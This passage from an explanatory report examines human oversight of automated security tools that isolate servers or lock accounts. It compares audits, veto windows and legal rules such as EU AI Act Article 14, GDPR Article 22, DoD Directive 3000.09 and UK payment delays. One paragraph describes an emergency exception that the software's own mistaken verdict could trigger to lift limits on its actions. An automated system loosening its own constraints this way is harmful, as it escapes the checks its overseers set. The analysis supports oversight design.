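The aftermath of the F-18 shooting fits this description closely. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how easy it was to foresee. He doubts that the crew even knew they had fired at an F-18. The director was the person closest to a failure that Hawley's team traced back through decades of design and training.

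Reviewers who act afterwards can end up in the same position. If the night analyst releases the shop's server at 9:00 a.m., a manager may ask why it stayed offline for six hours before asking why the software isolated it. A log that records when the software acted and when anybody told the analyst offers some protection. The accountability score from Kang and colleagues also shifts responsibility towards the company that runs the software.

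Elish's idea explains where blame tends to fall, but operators can still be at fault. An analyst who had the storage team's message open and approved the isolation anyway would deserve some of the blame.

#### Overseeing rules and samples

In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, who manages security threats in the aerospace industry, argues that people should audit the rules that govern AI agents instead of reviewing each action, while a supervisor confirms only unusual requests. He says that a person who reviews decisions made at machine speed becomes a rubber stamp, which adds delay and a false sense of security. The article is an opinion piece without data, but its premise that people judge single actions badly is consistent with the testers' approval of 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

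People who set rules can take a week, consult the storage team and argue with one another, without a queue of alerts waiting. But they can't foresee everything, and their exceptions may allow the original mistake to happen again. Kang and colleagues' scheme lets a company set different limits for maintenance periods, which would have protected the server if someone had declared a maintenance period. The scheme can also relax a limit in an emergency. If there is a severe sign of ransomware and a recent check that a system is trustworthy, it may temporarily let the software isolate a production machine that the rules normally protect. During the migration, the mass renaming would look like such a sign, so the software's mistaken verdict could help remove the limit on its own actions.

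Random samples can miss rare mistakes. If a company's software isolates 300 computers a month, two of them by mistake, auditors who examine 15 cases chosen at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. They would do better to examine every isolation of a customer-facing server and a random sample of the laptop isolations.

Tidwell wants agents to keep a permanent record of their reasoning for investigators to read. In the migration case, the agent would record that thousands of files changed names quickly, as they do in a ransomware attack. An auditor could follow every step without learning about the migration, just as the analyst did on the quiet afternoon. Auditors of single cases need to talk to the people the action affected, or they will miss the same information the software missed.

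Auditing samples is a form of post-execution review. Reviewers work without time pressure and check only a small share of the decisions, and what they learn can prevent the next wrongful isolation. But if the action was firing a missile, the review comes too late to save the people on board the target.

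## What laws and official guidance require

None of the laws in this section would have required anyone to approve the isolation of the shop's server beforehand or to end it within a set time. They mostly deal with weapons, payments and decisions about people, so a company that isolates its own server is largely free to choose its own safeguards. They still matter to a security team because some rules that don't cover isolating a server can cover disabling an account. Like the shop's owners, lawmakers have also had to decide when a person may step in, who that person is and how long they have.

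### Three powers in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that supplies such a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds in the safeguards or identifies measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text current to 27 July 2026) sets out three powers to intervene.

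Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act covers single decisions. The person overseeing the system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. An output can be disregarded only before it takes effect, as when an analyst sees a ransomware alert and leaves the server online, whereas it is reversed afterwards. The paragraph lists both, but applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a supplier whose software acts immediately could argue that a button to undo the action is enough.

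Reversing an output also doesn't fully undo its effects, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to sort out the half-moved files or make up for the lost orders.

Paragraph 4(e) covers the system as a whole. A person must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system must then halt "in a safe state". The 1978 scale left out this power to interrupt. Reaching a safe state is the difficult part for a security playbook, as in the earlier example of the half-finished password change. Stopping the software doesn't release the computers it has already isolated, so an analyst needs to be able to do both.

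Paragraph 5 is the only one of the three that always requires a human decision beforehand. It applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If cameras at a data centre match a visitor to a list of barred people, the company may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

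The two-person check is an approval rule with a second approver, but two guards who look at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. The check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest.

Article 14 sets no time for any of these powers. It requires safeguards that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. UN Regulation No. 157, by contrast, gives drivers ten seconds, which an inspector can test. Under Article 14, a supplier with a ten-minute veto window and one with no window could both claim to comply. The article does require that overseers can understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. But the shop's analyst would not have learned about the migration by being aware of that bias, and Green's objection that oversight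 rules can legitimise flawed systems also applies to this requirement.

### Which security tools the AI Act covers

Most software that isolates computers probably falls outside Article 14. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as biometrics, employment or critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. For critical infrastructure, such as water supply, the list covers only safety components. Recital 55, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes".

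The word "solely" limits the exclusion. A tool that only detects ransomware and isolates computers fits it, but one that also scores employees' behaviour might count as high-risk because of its use in employment.

A security tool that can endanger people by mistake is a harder case. The July 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the purpose. But a component with another purpose can still qualify if its failure endangers people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that chooses where to spray chemicals on a farm. The provider may only want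 to save chemicals, but the system could endanger people if it fails to account for anyone nearby.

A water company's security software might isolate the computer that monitors water pressure. Recital 55 suggests that the software is exempt because its purpose is cybersecurity, but the danger from a mistake is a reason not to exempt it. Recitals help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a supplier to water companies can be less certain than a supplier to shops about how the law applies to its software.

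The Commission previously took a stricter view. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission's preliminary interpretation treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. That interpretation predates the new definition, so it is a weak guide to the current law.

Suppliers do not have to comply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says it delayed the dates because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

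The same amendment softened a duty that applies beyond high-risk systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work, but now have to take measures to support that understanding. This reduces the legal pressure on a SOC to train the people who approve or reverse automated decisions.

### A right for the person locked out

People affected by an automated decision, like analysts, can sometimes ask for an override. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation generally may not subject someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or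 consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Suppose the online shop lets independent traders sell through its site. One of them signs in from a hotel abroad, and the security software disables the account. The trader loses sales until somebody restores it. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how serious the effect is. An employee who can't read email for an hour would probably have no claim, but a trader who loses a week's income might. Isolating the server doesn't by itself give anyone this right, because the decision is about a machine.

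The trader knows who was in the hotel, information that the analyst and the software both lack. The analyst had no such independent information in the migration case, but here one phone call may be enough to get it. However, an intruder who had taken over the account would tell the same story, so the analyst should call a number that the trader gave before the suspicious sign-in. The company also needs to let traders complain without signing in to the disabled account.

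The trader usually invokes the right after the decision has taken effect, when they discover the lockout. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to tell a person what it has done about such a request, and up to two more months if the request is complex or the organisation has many of them. A trader could go out of business in that time. A company that wants this right to limit the damage from false positives has to set itself a much shorter deadline.

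#### What counts as meaningful involvement

Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes quoted by Andrews, says companies working out how to oversee AI can take cues from the GDPR because it already requires a "meaningful" level of human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, this involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A help-desk worker who can only read the trader the software's risk score meets none of these requirements.

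The test also matters before a lockout takes effect. If an analyst genuinely considers the sign-in and then approves the lockout, the decision is not solely automated, and the trader can't rely on Article 22. If a company adds an "Approve" button just to escape the article, and the analyst clicks it every few seconds without looking at the evidence, the decision would still be solely automated because the human involvement would be a token gesture.

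The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with more permissive rules. Organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter restrictions when they use sensitive data, such as health data. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and allows ministers to add detail through regulations.

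The UK rules give the locked-out trader much the same safeguards as the EU rules, namely an explanation and a review by someone who can restore the account. The safeguards do not set a time limit in minutes or hours for either.

### Supervised weapons in US policy

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to this class, although it is often described as guaranteeing that a person can always stop such weapons.

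All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so the operator in effect approves the action beforehand. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. A commander might exercise judgment over it by deciding where and when to switch it on, much as a security team decides in advance which computers its software may isolate.

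Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them, but some supervised weapons are exempt. The exemption covers those that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against rapid or overwhelming attacks, provided the targets are objects and not people. It also covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

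Under the directive, if a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Without that input, it can't continue. This is the opposite of a veto window, in which the system acts unless an operator objects. However, the commander sets the time limit, and the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to react.

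The directive addresses some of the causes of the Patriot shootings by requiring realistic tests, training in the system's limits, and controls that clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Such controls might have warned the tactical director that putting the launchers on ready would let them fire.

None of this applies to security software, even in the military, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It therefore doesn't give a Pentagon analyst the power to release an isolated server.

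The directive's 2023 wording may also have been replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) described it as the latest version in March 2026, but in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. It points out that the memorandum already requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor outcomes and take corrective action. Corrective action after an outcome is a form of post-execution override.

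### US guidance on automated response

US civilian guidance is closer to the shop's problem, but leaves more of the choice to the organisation. Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control for automated responses to suspicious events. The organisation decides whom the system must notify and chooses the "least-disruptive" actions that will stop the event, which can include asking a person to respond. Another control lets a system shut itself down after specified violations, and advises organisations to consider whether such a shutdown conflicts with their plans for keeping services running.

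These controls would have helped the shop, but they don't specify whether to wait. Its owners would have had to decide who receives the alert at 3:00 a.m. and whether cutting off the whole server was the least disruptive way to stop the renaming, since blocking one program might have been enough. NIST also revised its incident response guidance in 2025 and based it on its general cybersecurity framework. The framework's examples of containment include both automatic actions and actions that responders choose manually.

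In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including Australia's, published guidance on platforms that run security playbooks. They warn that these platforms must not act against normal network activity or hinder human responders. The migration is the kind of normal activity they mean. The agencies describe the result a company should achieve but do not prescribe an approval rule or a veto window.

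Later that year, CISA and its partners were more cautious about AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. They recommend human oversight and failsafes, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The extra caution makes sense because, unlike a mistake at a shop, one at a chemical plant can injure people.

The Pentagon applies a stricter approval rule to its own programmers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must treat all AI-generated code as unverified, and developers remain accountable for it.

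This rule covers changes to software, not the actions the software then takes. If an AI agent rewrote the part of a program that decides when to isolate a server, a person would have to approve the new code, but not each isolation that followed.

### Four business days to stop a payment

UK payment law normally requires banks to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. That left little time to investigate authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) reported a change in the law that gave banks more time.

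A bank may now delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the payment order results from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the bank may use the delay to contact the payer or others, such as the police or another bank. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them. The delay may last no longer than necessary and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.

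The official explanatory memorandum, available from Better Regulation, describes this delay as up to a further 72 hours, but weekends can make it longer. If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to find grounds for suspicion. If it finds them, it can hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday, five calendar days after the normal deadline.

Banks can wait because the delay itself blocks the suspected fraud. The money stays in the customer's account while bank staff try to reach the customer, even if that takes an afternoon. The damage from waiting, D in the earlier comparison, is therefore close to zero for a held payment, but it may be enormous for ransomware.

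Holding a payment is more like isolating a server than delaying its isolation, because the bank stops the money first and a person then decides whether to lift the hold. A false positive can still do harm, since a customer whose payment is four days late might miss the completion date on a house. The law limits that harm by restricting how long the bank may hold the money, and makes the bank liable to the customer for interest and charges caused by the delay.

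A security team that already puts a time limit on isolation could adapt the rule about informing the payer by telling the owner why the software isolated the computer and asking for the information that would clear it. The time limit would have to be far shorter than four business days.

### When each rule lets a person intervene

The table includes the rules that have not yet taken effect. "None" means the text gives no fixed period for a person to intervene or respond.

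| Text | Point of intervention | Who may intervene | Time set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | Before or after execution | The person assigned to oversee the system | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | During operation | The person assigned to oversee the system | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a biometric match | At least two competent people, separately | None |
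| GDPR, Article 22 | Usually after the decision | A reviewer, at the request of the person affected | One month to report on the request, extendable by two |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Usually after the decision | A reviewer, at the request of the person affected | None in the safeguards themselves |
| US Directive 3000.09, supervised weapons (2023 text) | During an engagement | The operator | None, but before "unacceptable" damage |
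| NIST and CISA guidance on automated response | The organisation chooses | People the organisation names | None |
| Pentagon instruction on AI-assisted software | Before a critical change enters the software | A human reviewer | None |
| UK payment delay rule | Before the payment goes out | The bank, which may consult the payer and others | Until the end of the fourth business day |
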